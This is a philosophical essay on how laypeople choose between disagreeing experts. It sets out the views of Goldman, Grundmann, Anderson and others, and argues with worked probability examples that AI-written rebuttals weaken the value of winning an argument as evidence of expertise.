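# Choosing between rival experts when AI can win the argument for either side

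## The problem of choosing between rival experts

People settle many questions by asking someone who knows more than they do. When two such people give opposite answers, the person who asked has to decide which one to believe, usually without the knowledge to check what either says. Philosophers call this the novice/two-expert problem. *Experts* (2001), by Alvin Goldman, introduced the name. The paper belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. The problem arises for patients with conflicting diagnoses, for voters who hear economists disagree, and almost daily in court.

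In June 2025, for example, the jury in a Massachusetts murder trial heard rival crash-reconstruction experts. Prosecutors alleged that Karen Read had reversed her SUV into her boyfriend, the police officer John O'Keefe, and left him to die in a blizzard. According to Fox News' *Jury skepticism of experts could determine outcome in Karen Read murder trial* (2025), the defence relied on Daniel Wolfe, a director at a crash-reconstruction firm, who had staged test collisions with a dummy to discredit that allegation. The prosecutor attacked the tests because the dummy was much smaller than O'Keefe, Wolfe had switched between types of dummy arm without mentioning it in his main testimony, and he had run only one test at each speed. Judson Welcher, a reconstruction specialist, testified for the prosecution.

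A juror with no training in mechanics can understand all of those criticisms, but she cannot tell how much a small dummy distorts the result, or whether one test per speed is careless or normal in the field. Jack Lu, a retired Massachusetts judge, told Fox News that he expected the jurors to disbelieve both reconstructionists. The jury acquitted Read of second-degree murder, according to Court TV's *Weird Science* (2025), but we can't tell from the verdict which expert was right about the physics, since jurors must acquit whenever they have a reasonable doubt.

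Goldman asks whether a layperson in this juror's position can justifiably trust one witness more than the other, and on what basis. A juror who picks the better scientist by tossing a coin has the right answer but no justification for it. She doesn't need to accept either witness's view outright, since a good reason to lean towards one of them would be enough. Goldman calls the witnesses "putative" experts because the juror can't assume that both of them, or even one, really is an expert. He also stipulates that the layperson remains a layperson. Enough study might remove the problem, but she lacks the time, money or ability to do it before she has to decide.

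### Why the layperson's own opinions do not help

Scientists rate one another by checking how often a colleague is right about things they already understand. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose account Goldman takes up, calls this calibration. A chemist can judge a colleague directly, by comparing the colleague's views with her own, or indirectly, by relying on other chemists whose views she has already tested that way. Both methods start from the chemist's own opinions about chemistry. A layperson has no such opinions, or does not trust them enough to use them. Thomas Grundmann, in a later paper also called *Experts*, adds that agreement with a layperson would be a poor test even if there were plenty of opinions to compare, because lay beliefs about a specialised subject may be mostly false, and a competent expert would then contradict most of them.

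A general policy of believing what people say is no better. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman answers that this principle favours both witnesses equally. The juror cannot believe both, because their claims contradict each other, so she needs evidence about the witnesses themselves.

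When two eyewitnesses give different accounts of a robbery, a juror who did not see it can still find out whether each of them was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether there is comparable evidence about people who claim to know a science.

The doubt that a layperson can tell which expert to trust is very old. In Plato's *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. The examiner would have to find out whether the man's statements about health and disease are true and his treatments correct, and nobody could do either without knowing medicine. It seems to follow that only a doctor can expose a false doctor, and that most patients cannot.

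### Hardwig's claim that lay trust is blind

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gave the doubt its modern form, although he aimed to defend trust in experts. He argued that a layperson without evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig believed that relativity physics is correct, but doubted that he could ever obtain the evidence himself, because he had struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus. He thought such deference was more rational than thinking for oneself, because people who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But laypeople who defer in this way cannot assess what they accept. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig described their trust as "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, dropped the qualifier.

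Disagreement between experts is a problem for this account. Hardwig granted that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding what to believe. The rational course is to suspend belief or, where that is impossible, to choose a belief for admittedly non-rational reasons. He allowed some exceptions. If the experts can be ranked, the layperson can follow the best of them, although the best may disagree too. A layperson may also refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

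Goldman thinks Hardwig conceded too much. The juror lacks the scientists' reasons for their conclusions, but she may have her own reasons for thinking that one scientist's reasons are better than the other's. Goldman claims only that laypeople can have such reasons, not that they always do or that the reasons come easily.

### What makes someone an expert

According to Goldman, experts in a subject hold more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people do. They must also know a substantial body of truths about it, since being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. Goldman admits that this threshold is very vague. Experts also need the skills to reach true answers to new questions in the subject. He considers someone who knows only the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it an expert in a weaker sense.

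By this definition, if two witnesses in court disagree across a whole field and one of them is largely wrong, that one is not an expert in the strong sense, whatever degrees he or she holds. Goldman distinguishes experts in this sense from reputational experts, whom many people believe to be experts, rightly or not.

Hardwig had left truth out of his definition of an expert because it is often impossible, even for experts, to say whose view is true. He tied expertise to sustained and systematic inquiry, which makes an opinion less likely to be mistaken but doesn't guarantee that it is true. Grundmann objects to truth-based definitions with the case of Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but can get answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can form any number of mathematical beliefs this way, nearly all of them true, without being a mathematician himself. Grundmann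 therefore defines experts by the evidence they possess and their skill in reasoning from it, and also requires a minimum level of competence.

For someone choosing whom to believe, this dispute matters less than it might seem. A juror who followed Max on a point of mathematics would be right nearly every time, which is what she wants. She is looking for outward signs that accompany true answers, and Goldman's definition at least gives her the right goal.

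### Statements a layperson can check and statements she cannot

Expert testimony mixes two kinds of statement. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to the expert's field and the layperson has no way of knowing whether it is true. A statement is exoteric when the layperson can find out whether it is true, either at the time or later. Some esoteric statements are unintelligible to laypeople, usually because of their technical vocabulary. Laypeople can understand others but still cannot judge whether they are true.

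Wolfe's cross-examination contained both kinds of claim. Any juror could check with a tape measure whether the dummy was smaller than O'Keefe. Jurors could also understand the claim that a dummy of that size gives misleading results, but hardly any of them could assess it.

Experts' arguments can give a layperson only limited help in choosing between them. Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect argumentative justification. A hearer has direct justification for a conclusion when she is justified in accepting the premises and in thinking that they support it, as when a mathematician learns from a colleague's proof. Laypeople mostly can't get this kind of justification from a dispute between experts, because many of the premises are esoteric and laypeople usually can't judge how strongly they support the conclusion. If one expert says the evidence strongly favours the conclusion and the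 other denies it, the layperson is badly placed to tell who is right. She can't go by which case feels more convincing either, because, as Grundmann points out, laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive.

Indirect argumentative justification requires less of the hearer. She infers from the way an expert argued that this expert probably knows more, and so is probably right. Suppose one expert rebuts every point the other makes, while the other never manages a rebuttal. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, distinguishes it from debating skill, and takes it as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of greater expertise. This is an inference to the best explanation, because superior knowledge would best explain the superior performance. A juror who cannot follow the physics can still attempt it, because the inference is about the speakers. It fails wherever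 something other than knowledge explains the performance equally well.

### Five cues and a way to measure them

How well an expert argues is only one of the cues, or outward signs of expertise, that a layperson might rely on. Goldman lists five sources of evidence and does not claim that the list is complete.

- The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's. For the reasons above, these help a layperson mostly by the indirect route.
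- Agreement from other putative experts. Meta's lawyers appealed to something like this when they cast doubt on social media addiction by noting that psychiatry's main diagnostic manual does not list it, a dispute described in the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026).
- Appraisals by "meta-experts", people in a position to rate the experts themselves. Degrees, accreditations and work experience belong here, since the institution that grants a credential vouches for its holder.
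- Interests and biases. A witness who makes a living by testifying for one side has a motive to give that side strong testimony, and the motive can distort even a sincere opinion.
- Track record, meaning how often an expert's past answers proved correct. Laypeople can use it only where the truth later came into plain view, yet Goldman thinks it may be the best source of the five.

Grundmann's list of positive signs overlaps with this one. It adds success in teaching, which he eventually rejects, and admission to the scientific community, which he ends up relying on.

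A doctorate and a quick rebuttal are very different things, and comparing them takes a common measure. Probability theory supplies one in the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Goldman uses the ratio to work out what the agreement of additional experts is worth, but it applies to any cue. To update on a cue, multiply the odds given to the claim beforehand by the ratio:

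odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(cue, if the claim is true) / P(cue, if the claim is false)

Suppose that in some kind of dispute 60 per cent of the experts who are right hold a certain credential, compared with 30 per cent of those who are wrong. The ratio is 2, so learning that one of two opposing witnesses holds the credential should double a juror's odds that this witness is right. If she first thought the two equally likely to be right, her odds should go from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of two in three. If she had started at 1:4, they should rise only to 1:2, or one in three. If she then learns that the other witness also holds the credential, her odds should halve, returning to where they started (assuming that one witness's credential has no bearing on the other's). A cue with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and one with a ratio below 1 counts against the witness who has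 it.

The measure also gives some reason to side with Ben Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, which rejects Hardwig's view that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are no evidence for what the expert asserts. If experts of a certain kind assert a claim more often when it is true than when it is false, hearing one of them assert it raises the odds that it is true, as evidence ordinarily does.

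The difficulty is that nobody tells a juror that 60 percent of the experts who are right show a cue, compared with 30 percent of those who are wrong. She needs some reason to think the cue is more common among experts who are right, and a reason that held for one generation of witnesses may not hold for the next.

Language models give us a reason to look at those grounds again. A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way. A user can ask one to argue that an SUV struck a man, or that it did not, and it will write a case for either conclusion and reply to the user's objections. Because the user chose the conclusion, the program's defense of it is no sign that the evidence supports it. Lawyers have always argued for the side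 that hired them, and Goldman already worried about well-coached witnesses, but coaching takes time and money, while quacks and scientists alike can use a chatbot.

A layperson may therefore be listening to two experts who can both use such a program. Which of the five cues still have a likelihood ratio above 1 when software can write a defence of either side on request?

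## The view that performance in argument reveals the better expert

Goldman starts with argument, the cue that requires the least from a layperson. She does not have to know who trained the experts or look up their past predictions. Goldman thinks she can sometimes be justified in trusting one of them more just from watching them argue.

### Two steps from a debate to the truth

In Goldman's case of dialectical superiority, one expert answers every point with what at least looks like a rebuttal, and the other rebuts none. The layperson can't judge whether the rebuttals are sound, but she can see which points got an answer. Goldman says the expert who answers is doing better in "formal" dialectical terms. He thinks the layperson may reasonably take this as a sign that this expert has more information, a better method for using it, or both.

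The inference has two steps, one from performance to superior knowledge and one from superior knowledge to probable truth. Either step can go wrong, so a layperson should be less confident in the conclusion than if only one step were in doubt.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the expert who dominates a debate is the better informed of the two 80 per cent of the time, and that when two experts contradict each other, the better informed one is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that winning is evidence of being right only because it is evidence of knowing more. The winner is then better informed and right in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of debates, and less informed but right in another 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 per cent. A layperson who began undecided should therefore give the winner a 65 per cent chance of being right. If the winner were better informed only half the time, that chance would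 be 50 per cent however reliable the better informed expert was, so winning is evidence of being right only if winners tend to know more.

The view also requires that the layperson can see the debate. Goldman notes that she may hear only the experts' conclusions, or read a shortened second-hand account in the press, while the detailed arguments appear in a journal or at a conference she never sees. A trial gives her more, though not quite what Goldman describes. In the Karen Read case, a prosecutor attacked Daniel Wolfe's crash tests in cross-examination. A juror who thought Wolfe answered badly would have learned something about him, but also about how well a lawyer had prepared.

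### Why knowledge is supposed to explain the win

An inference to the best explanation concludes that the hypothesis that best explains an observation is probably true, as when someone finds a puddle under a pipe joint and concludes that the joint leaks. In the debate, the observation is that one expert made most of the rebuttals. Superior knowledge would explain this, but so would better training in rhetoric, or an opponent who is shy or slept badly. Goldman does not spell out why knowledge is a better explanation than these. He needs the further premise that good rebuttals are hard for human beings to produce without knowledge.

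The premise is plausible for two reasons. First, the opponent chooses which points to raise, so a bluffer can't rehearse an answer to all of them. He may get away with one vague reply, but to give many pertinent ones he must either know the field or prepare so much that he learns a good deal of it. Second, the opponent can do some of the checking that the layperson can't. A competent opponent has every reason to object to nonsense and normally would, so the lack of an objection is some evidence that the expert's replies aren't nonsense.

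The likelihood ratio makes the role of the premise explicit:

P(one-sided run of rebuttals, if the speaker knows more) / P(one-sided run of rebuttals, if the speaker knows less)

The ratio's denominator is small only because speakers who know less find it hard to keep producing rebuttals. If they could do so easily, as AI may now allow, the ratio would fall towards 1.

Even an honest and well-informed winner can be wrong. Someone who is an expert only in Goldman's weaker sense knows the literature, which is very useful in a debate, but may be largely mistaken about the subject itself. A person who has spent twenty years collecting objections to a theory may well out-argue a specialist who is right about it but has never had to defend it. A layperson who correctly concluded that the winner had read more would still be wrong to believe him.

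### Polish that money can buy

Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly the experts reply. An expert who answers at once may have already met the opponent's points and worked out counterarguments, which suggests a better grasp of the material. But he calls such signs "far more tenuous" than unanswered rebuttals, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He therefore calls the use of indirect argumentative justification a very delicate matter.

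Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, whose *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) discusses how judges and juries rely on a witness's demeanour. As Goldman reports it, Brewer's point is that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Brewer finds such a market among the sophists, who taught rhetoric for money in ancient Greece, and in adversarial legal systems, where each side brings its own experts. A lawyer with several qualified candidates has good reason to hire the one who comes across best. If both sides hire this way, a confident manner becomes about as common among witnesses who are wrong as among those who are right, and a juror can learn almost nothing from it.

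Brewer is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether laypeople can judge between experts. He imagines asking a dozen non-mathematicians to decide whether Andrew Wiles really proved Fermat's Last Theorem, after hearing from mathematicians on both sides. He thinks American courts do something disturbingly similar. Jurors who do not understand the aims and methods of science fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanour, and he considers choices made this way epistemically arbitrary. He argues that they also violate a norm he calls intellectual due process, which forbids such arbitrary legal decisions.

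Goldman can accept the warning about demeanour and still defend dialectical superiority. A witness can learn in an afternoon to speak slowly and look at the jury, but learning to answer an unforeseen technical objection takes much longer. But jurors see the manner and the answers together, so they would have to discount the manner while counting the answers.

### A television debate about diesel fumes

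Grundmann doubts that laypeople can identify the better expert by performance in argument. He thinks a useful sign of expertise must make expertise likely and be something laypeople can observe, and that performance in argument meets only one of these conditions at a time. Anyone can observe how readily a speaker raises objections and how fast the replies come, but a quack may do as well as a real expert, or better. If we count only good objections and correct answers, the sign becomes reliable, but only an expert can tell which those are. He concludes that skill in argument deserves little weight.

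His test case is a German dispute over nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines emit. EU law had made a World Health Organization guideline of 40 micrograms per cubic metre a binding limit, and in 2018 German politicians were discussing bans on diesel cars in cities. At the end of that year the German Society for Pneumology published a position paper, based on a meta-analysis of 400 papers, in which it argued that nitrogen oxides harm elderly and ill people even below the limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, wrote a reply that 113 others co-signed, most of them doctors. He argued that if small breaches of the limit were toxic, regular smokers, who inhale concentrations a million times higher, would die within a few months. He also accused the epidemiologists of mistaking correlation for causation.

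In January 2019 Köhler met the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on a television talk show. By Grundmann's account, Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly, citing numbers and countless studies. Both had the title of professor. The next day the press reported that the audience was baffled.

Grundmann thinks a quick Wikipedia search would have settled whom to trust. Wichmann was a renowned researcher who was still studying the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field shared his view. Köhler ran a hospital and had written a textbook on lung medicine, but had done no research on nitrogen oxides.

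The case is good evidence that a lively speaker can impress an audience without having the better scientific credentials, but it is weaker evidence against Goldman. Grundmann describes a difference in wit and fluency, which Goldman had already called unreliable, and doesn't say that Wichmann left Köhler's points unanswered. He also identifies the better expert by research record and scientific agreement, the cues he prefers. Viewers who already doubted those cues would learn only that the cues and the debate favored different experts.

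Still, the example shows how hard it is to apply Goldman's distinction without expertise. Köhler's point about smokers sounds like something viewers can check for themselves, since everyone knows that smokers live longer than a few months. But it takes a toxicologist to judge whether cigarette smoke can be compared with years of breathing street air.

Grundmann orders the cues differently. A layperson should first rule out anyone who shows signs of fraud, bias or a vested interest, though the absence of these signs doesn't make anyone an expert. She should then ask whether the person belongs to the scientific community. Grundmann argues that science, when it works properly, admits only trained or talented people, leaves room for rival positions, and rewards rigour, so its members are probably at least minimally competent. If they disagree, she should follow the majority view. This presumption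 no longer holds if she learns, perhaps from journalists, that a field has shut out dissent, as Soviet genetics did under Trofim Lysenko.

He gives the other cues only marginal value for laypeople. Success in teaching doesn't show expertise, because people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. Degrees and awards mostly reflect past competence. His example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

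### Refusing to answer as a sign against an expert

Grundmann takes his warning signs from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), which gives argument a more limited and safer use. Anderson aims to show that citizens with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on scientific questions. They need to assess a speaker's expertise, honesty, and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other inquirers who object.

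She ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists with doctorates in other fields, to people who regularly publish research in the field, and then to its leaders. The weight a speaker deserves rises steeply over the top three levels. She judges honesty mostly by warning signs, such as conflicts of interest, quotations out of context, or persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

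Anderson treats performance in argument as a matter of responsibility. In Anderson's example, an opponent of evolution claims that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist replies by listing the fossils that connect a four-legged land animal to modern whales, across which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The opponent then repeats that there are no transitional fossils. Even a layperson who knows nothing about whales can recognise this behaviour, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality and defines as continuing to make a claim without responding to a public refutation of it.

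The test is deliberately undemanding. Anderson says that if the opponent had answered that two of the fossil animals were reptiles, and so couldn't be ancestors of whales, nobody could fault him for dialogic irrationality. His answer would be false, but it would have the form of a rational response, and a layperson can judge only the form. She also doesn't require scientists to respond to every rival theory. The test applies only where a layperson can verify that the two sides have engaged each other.

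We learn much more when someone fails a test like this than when they pass it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95 per cent of the experts who are right pass, and so do 80 per cent of those who are wrong. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which barely changes the odds. Failing has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, which turns even odds into 1:4. Goldman treats good argument as a reason to trust the speaker, whereas on Anderson's criteria the way someone argues is mainly a possible reason to trust them less.

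Anderson's main example also takes place over years, in print, where speaking quickly is not much help. In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann and two colleagues published a reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years, which showed an unprecedented recent rise. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick attacked it in 2003. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers published new work with better data, and other scientists found the same pattern by different methods. Anderson says that opponents nevertheless ignored these later findings and went on alleging fraud in the 1998 paper.

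A layperson doesn't need to understand the statistics to notice that one side revised its work while the other kept repeating an old charge. But few laypeople would read the exchange itself. Anderson sends them to Wikipedia, so they depend on someone else's summary of who answered whom.

Anderson thinks laypeople should accept a consensus among trustworthy experts even if a handful of scientists dissent, and should suspend judgement until there is one. Goldman thinks that even when a field is divided, a debate might justify a layperson in leaning one way. Jurors, and patients who need treatment this month, can't wait for a consensus, so Goldman's cue would be most useful in cases like theirs, if it worked.

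Anderson claims only that laypeople can apply her criteria, and she grants that many don't. She reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which participants saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values judged the author a trustworthy expert, and 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. The credentials hadn't changed, so participants were apparently judging the expert by the conclusion.

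### Experts with something to gain

Goldman's step from knowledge to truth assumes that the better expert believes the position they are defending. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Alexander Guerrero (2016) focuses on situations where we can't assume this, which he calls strategic expertise contexts. In these, both parties know that one has far more expertise, and the expert's interests differ enough from the layperson's to give the layperson some reason for distrust. His examples include a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was unavoidable, and a scientist who wants a grant.

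Guerrero doesn't claim that experts in these situations usually lie. They may be speaking for some purpose other than to inform, and carefully selected true statements can serve that purpose. He also points out that an expert is more likely to know the truth, but a layperson is less able to notice when an expert's statement is implausible, or to confirm it with anyone who isn't also an expert.

Guerrero's concern affects how much weight any testimony deserves, so it is more than another cue to consider alongside performance in argument. It also creates a problem for Goldman's inference. Suppose the better-informed of two hired witnesses defends a conclusion that she privately thinks is false. She may rebut everything her opponent says because she knows more. A juror could then correctly infer that she is the better expert and go on to accept a false conclusion. A layperson therefore has reason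 to ask who is paying the witnesses before asking who won the argument. If both sides are paying, Guerrero's own questions remain: whether anyone can form justified beliefs in such situations, and whether institutions could make the testimony more reliable.

The supposed expert may also be an AI system. In her Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, Elizabeth Seger asks how laypeople can form justified beliefs about what human experts tell them, and how people who use AI systems can do the same without becoming experts themselves. She calls both relationships "epistemically imbalanced" because the source can reach conclusions in ways the person asking couldn't reproduce or, in some cases, even understand.

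Her example is a physician who describes a cancer treatment and then tries to explain the choice of drugs, doses and timings. If the explanation is detailed enough to be strong evidence for the treatment, the patient probably lacks the expertise to recognise that it is. Goldman raised this difficulty for direct argumentative justification, and it also arises when someone asks an AI system to explain its answer.

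Seger models the relationship between users and AI systems on the relationship between laypeople and human experts. She connects both to what she and her colleagues call epistemic security, a condition in which people can reliably identify true information or trustworthy sources, whether human or technological. Her approach is attractive because philosophers have worked on the human case for much longer. But dialectical superiority may not be as good a sign of expertise in an AI system. Goldman's inference depends on how hard it is for a person to keep answering objections without knowing the subject, and this may not be hard for an AI system.

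## The view that performance stops being evidence once AI can supply it to either side

Winning an argument is evidence of being right only if people who are right win more often than people who are wrong. There is some reason to think this happens when human experts argue without AI. A witness who doesn't know the field usually runs out of answers, and witnesses who know it are more often right.

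A witness with a language model need not run out of replies. He can type in an objection and the conclusion he wants to defend, and get a reply in a few seconds. He could get a reply defending the opposite conclusion in the same way. If the model defends either conclusion equally well, his chance of winning is the same whether he is right or wrong, so a layperson who sees him win learns nothing about whether he is right.

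We can call an expert's dialectical superiority "manufactured" when it comes from a system that could have produced it equally well for the opposite conclusion. The expert's arguments may still be good and the conclusion true, but the superiority is not evidence that the conclusion is true. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees gives the correct reading for every healthy patient, but nobody can use it to find out who is healthy.

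Researchers who study AI debate deliberately set up systems to argue an assigned side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each AI debater defends one of two opposing statements for three rounds before a judge. It is instructed to find flaws in its opponent's arguments, counter the opponent's criticisms, and never concede. When human experts argue, a concession or an awkward silence may be the most useful thing a layperson notices, and a debater that follows these instructions will produce neither. Anyone who asks a chatbot to defend a chosen position sets up something similar.

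### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Witnesses A and B contradict each other, and a juror starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. Suppose that when neither has help from AI, the witness who is right wins 70 per cent of exchanges. If A wins, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, and the juror should be 70 per cent confident that A is right.

Now suppose that only A has an AI system, one good enough to win 95 per cent of exchanges against an unaided opponent whichever side A defends. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the juror should stay at 50 per cent even though A's performance is more impressive than before.

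Usually she won't know whether A had help. Suppose she knows that B had none and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A did, whether A is right or wrong. She then has to average over the two possibilities:

P(A wins, if A is right) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825

P(A wins, if A is wrong) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625

The ratio is 1.32, so her confidence in A should rise only to 57 per cent. Even without proof that A used AI, the suspicion removes about two-thirds of the win's value as evidence. Speakers with help win more often, so after seeing A win she should also raise her estimate of the chance that A had help, to about 66 per cent. A loses just as much credit even if A is an honest expert who prepared alone.

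The result is worse if the people who are wrong use AI more. Suppose A uses AI 80 per cent of the time when wrong, but only 20 per cent of the time when right. A would then win 75 per cent of exchanges when right (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70) and 82 per cent when wrong (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30). The ratio of these rates is 0.91, so the juror's confidence should fall to 48 per cent, and winning counts slightly against the winner. On these figures, even if speakers who are right never used AI, those who are wrong would have to use it more than about 62 per cent of the time before a win counted against the winner.

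If B wins despite a 50 per cent chance that A had help, the juror should be 68 per cent confident that B is right, almost as confident as if AI did not exist. So a win can still be evidence when the juror knows that the winner had no help. This is hard to know, though. A court can keep phones away from a witness on the stand, but it can't easily stop him from practising for a month beforehand against a chatbot that plays the opposing lawyer.

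### Why it doesn't help to exclude debating skill

Goldman specified that by dialectical superiority he did not mean merely greater debating skill, so charm, speed and a good voice do not count toward it. If a clerk wrote down an exchange between two experts as a plain list of objections and replies, most of the debating skill would be gone, but the rebuttals would remain. A language model can supply those rebuttals, so Goldman's qualification does not exclude its contribution.

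Goldman's cue is especially easy to manufacture because it requires only "ostensible" rebuttals. He could hardly have required sound ones, since a layperson who could tell sound rebuttals from unsound ones would not need the cue.

If the definition counted only sound rebuttals, AI would help the wrong side much less, because many of the rebuttals it produced for that side would be faulty. But the juror would have no way to tell which rebuttals to count. Grundmann had already made this objection about human debaters, where it was less damaging because even ostensible rebuttals were hard for people without knowledge to produce.

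They found it hard partly because they could not rehearse answers to objections that somebody else would choose. A language model removes most of that difficulty, since its user can wait for the objection and then ask for an answer. An opponent can still show that the answer is nonsense, but the user can then ask for a reply to that too, and the layperson sees one more point that has a reply. This does not settle whether an opponent with equally good AI would do better.

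If today's chatbots had existed in January 2019, when Dieter Köhler and Heinz-Erich Wichmann debated diesel fumes on German television, Köhler could have asked one for an objection to every study Wichmann cited. It might have suggested that the researchers had not separated the effect of nitrogen oxides from the effects of noise or poverty near busy roads. Some of the objections might have been fair and others might have concerned problems the studies had already dealt with, but viewers could not have told which were which. Someone preparing Wichmann could likewise have asked for a short answer to the point about smokers, for instance that the limit is meant to protect elderly and ill people, who breathe street air day and night.

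AI weakens Anderson's warning sign for a similar reason. The opponent of evolution in her example failed the test because he repeated his claim without answering the point about the whales. Even a false answer would have been enough to pass. A chatbot can write such an answer, so a stubborn speaker can use it to pass without changing his mind. If nearly everyone passes, a layperson learns little from a pass, and the few who fail may be the ones who didn't use AI.

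### The orator and the doctor

A version of this worry appears in Plato's *Gorgias*. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused to take medicine or have surgery. The doctor could not persuade them, but Gorgias could, using only rhetoric. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for a post as doctor, the assembly would choose the orator.

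Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only before an audience that doesn't know medicine. So when the orator wins, someone who lacks knowledge is beating someone who has it, before listeners who also lack it. The orator doesn't need to learn how things really are, only how to make the ignorant think he knows more than the experts. Gorgias isn't embarrassed by this, and asks whether it isn't very convenient to learn one art and do as well as the specialists in all the others.

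Goldman could answer that Gorgias is describing debating skill. An ancient orator who knew no medicine could move a crowd, but if a doctor had raised a specific point about fevers and the audience had insisted on a specific answer, he would have had to change the subject or learn something about fevers. An orator today can get that answer from AI, in medical vocabulary, without learning any medicine or paying for years of study with a teacher like Gorgias.

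Rhetoric served the truth, or at least the doctor's opinion, in the story about the patients, but it would have served the impostor before the assembly. Gorgias sees that his art works for both, and compares it to boxing. If a pupil uses his training to hit his father, he says, we should blame the pupil and not the trainer. That may be fair to the trainer, but it doesn't help a patient decide whom to believe.

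Because of Socrates' point about the audience, the argument against relying on performance applies only to people who have to infer expertise from it. Doctors can judge an AI-written rebuttal about fevers directly, just as they could have judged the orator.

### A language model and eleven criteria

Parker DuVall's master's thesis in philosophy at Colorado State University, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), applies the philosophers' tests for expertise to language models. DuVall thinks a model can have both the knowledge and the skill that Goldman requires of an expert, because it can use its training data to answer questions nobody has asked it before, even if it doesn't grasp the answers as a person would.

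DuVall thinks some models can also meet Grundmann's definition, which is based on evidence and skill in reasoning from it, but that each model must qualify separately in each field. Good grounds for treating a model as an expert on organic chemistry don't justify trusting it on algebra, or trusting a different model on chemistry.

A layperson would still have to recognise such an expert, so DuVall collects eleven criteria of credibility from Goldman, Grundmann and the philosopher Carlo Martini. Credibility here is how trustworthy a source appears to an outsider, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. In DuVall's judgement a model can, in principle, meet eight of the eleven:

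- agreement with the consensus of the field
- approval by people who are already experts
- a good track record
- success in teaching laypeople
- care about questions outside its field
- awareness of gaps in its knowledge within the field
- consistency
- the ability to tell similar cases apart

The list omits skill in answering objections, which DuVall calls dialectical competence. Human experts tend not to give replies they couldn't stand behind, so a quick and effective answer from one of them is a good sign of expertise. A language model, however, can answer any objection on almost any topic, apart from requests its developer has trained it to refuse, such as those for malicious software. Its replies will probably sound true but may not be. DuVall concludes that dialectical competence does not reliably reveal expertise in a language model.

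Part of this reasoning rests on how fast models respond, which Goldman already considered a weak sign. The point about human reluctance is stronger. If people without a good answer tend to keep quiet, then a person's reply is some evidence that they have one. A model's reply is not, because a model nearly always has something to say.

DuVall also considers a single model, whereas Goldman's layperson faces two rivals. The conclusion applies to Goldman's case only if a human expert can pass off a model's replies as his own. This is easy in a written exchange, such as a newspaper dispute between experts or a pair of reports to a court, but much harder under live cross-examination, unless he has guessed the questions in advance.

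The two remaining criteria are freedom from bias and membership of the scientific community. DuVall thinks no model can meet the first, because models absorb human biases from the writing they learn from. DuVall also notes that a company could train its model to favour the company's own message. On the second, DuVall simply assumes that Grundmann did not have language models in mind.

A score of eight out of eleven is weaker evidence than it seems, because DuVall treats any expert that meets even one criterion as at least minimally credible. That credibility depends mostly on the source really being an expert, which a layperson can't check directly.

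Some of the eight are also easy to manufacture. DuVall points out that a user can make a model more consistent by lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Consistency, as DuVall defines it, doesn't depend on truth, so someone who always defended the same mistaken theory of heat would count as consistent. A model could therefore help a witness defend a false theory without contradicting himself.

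### The dispute over whether AI systems can be experts

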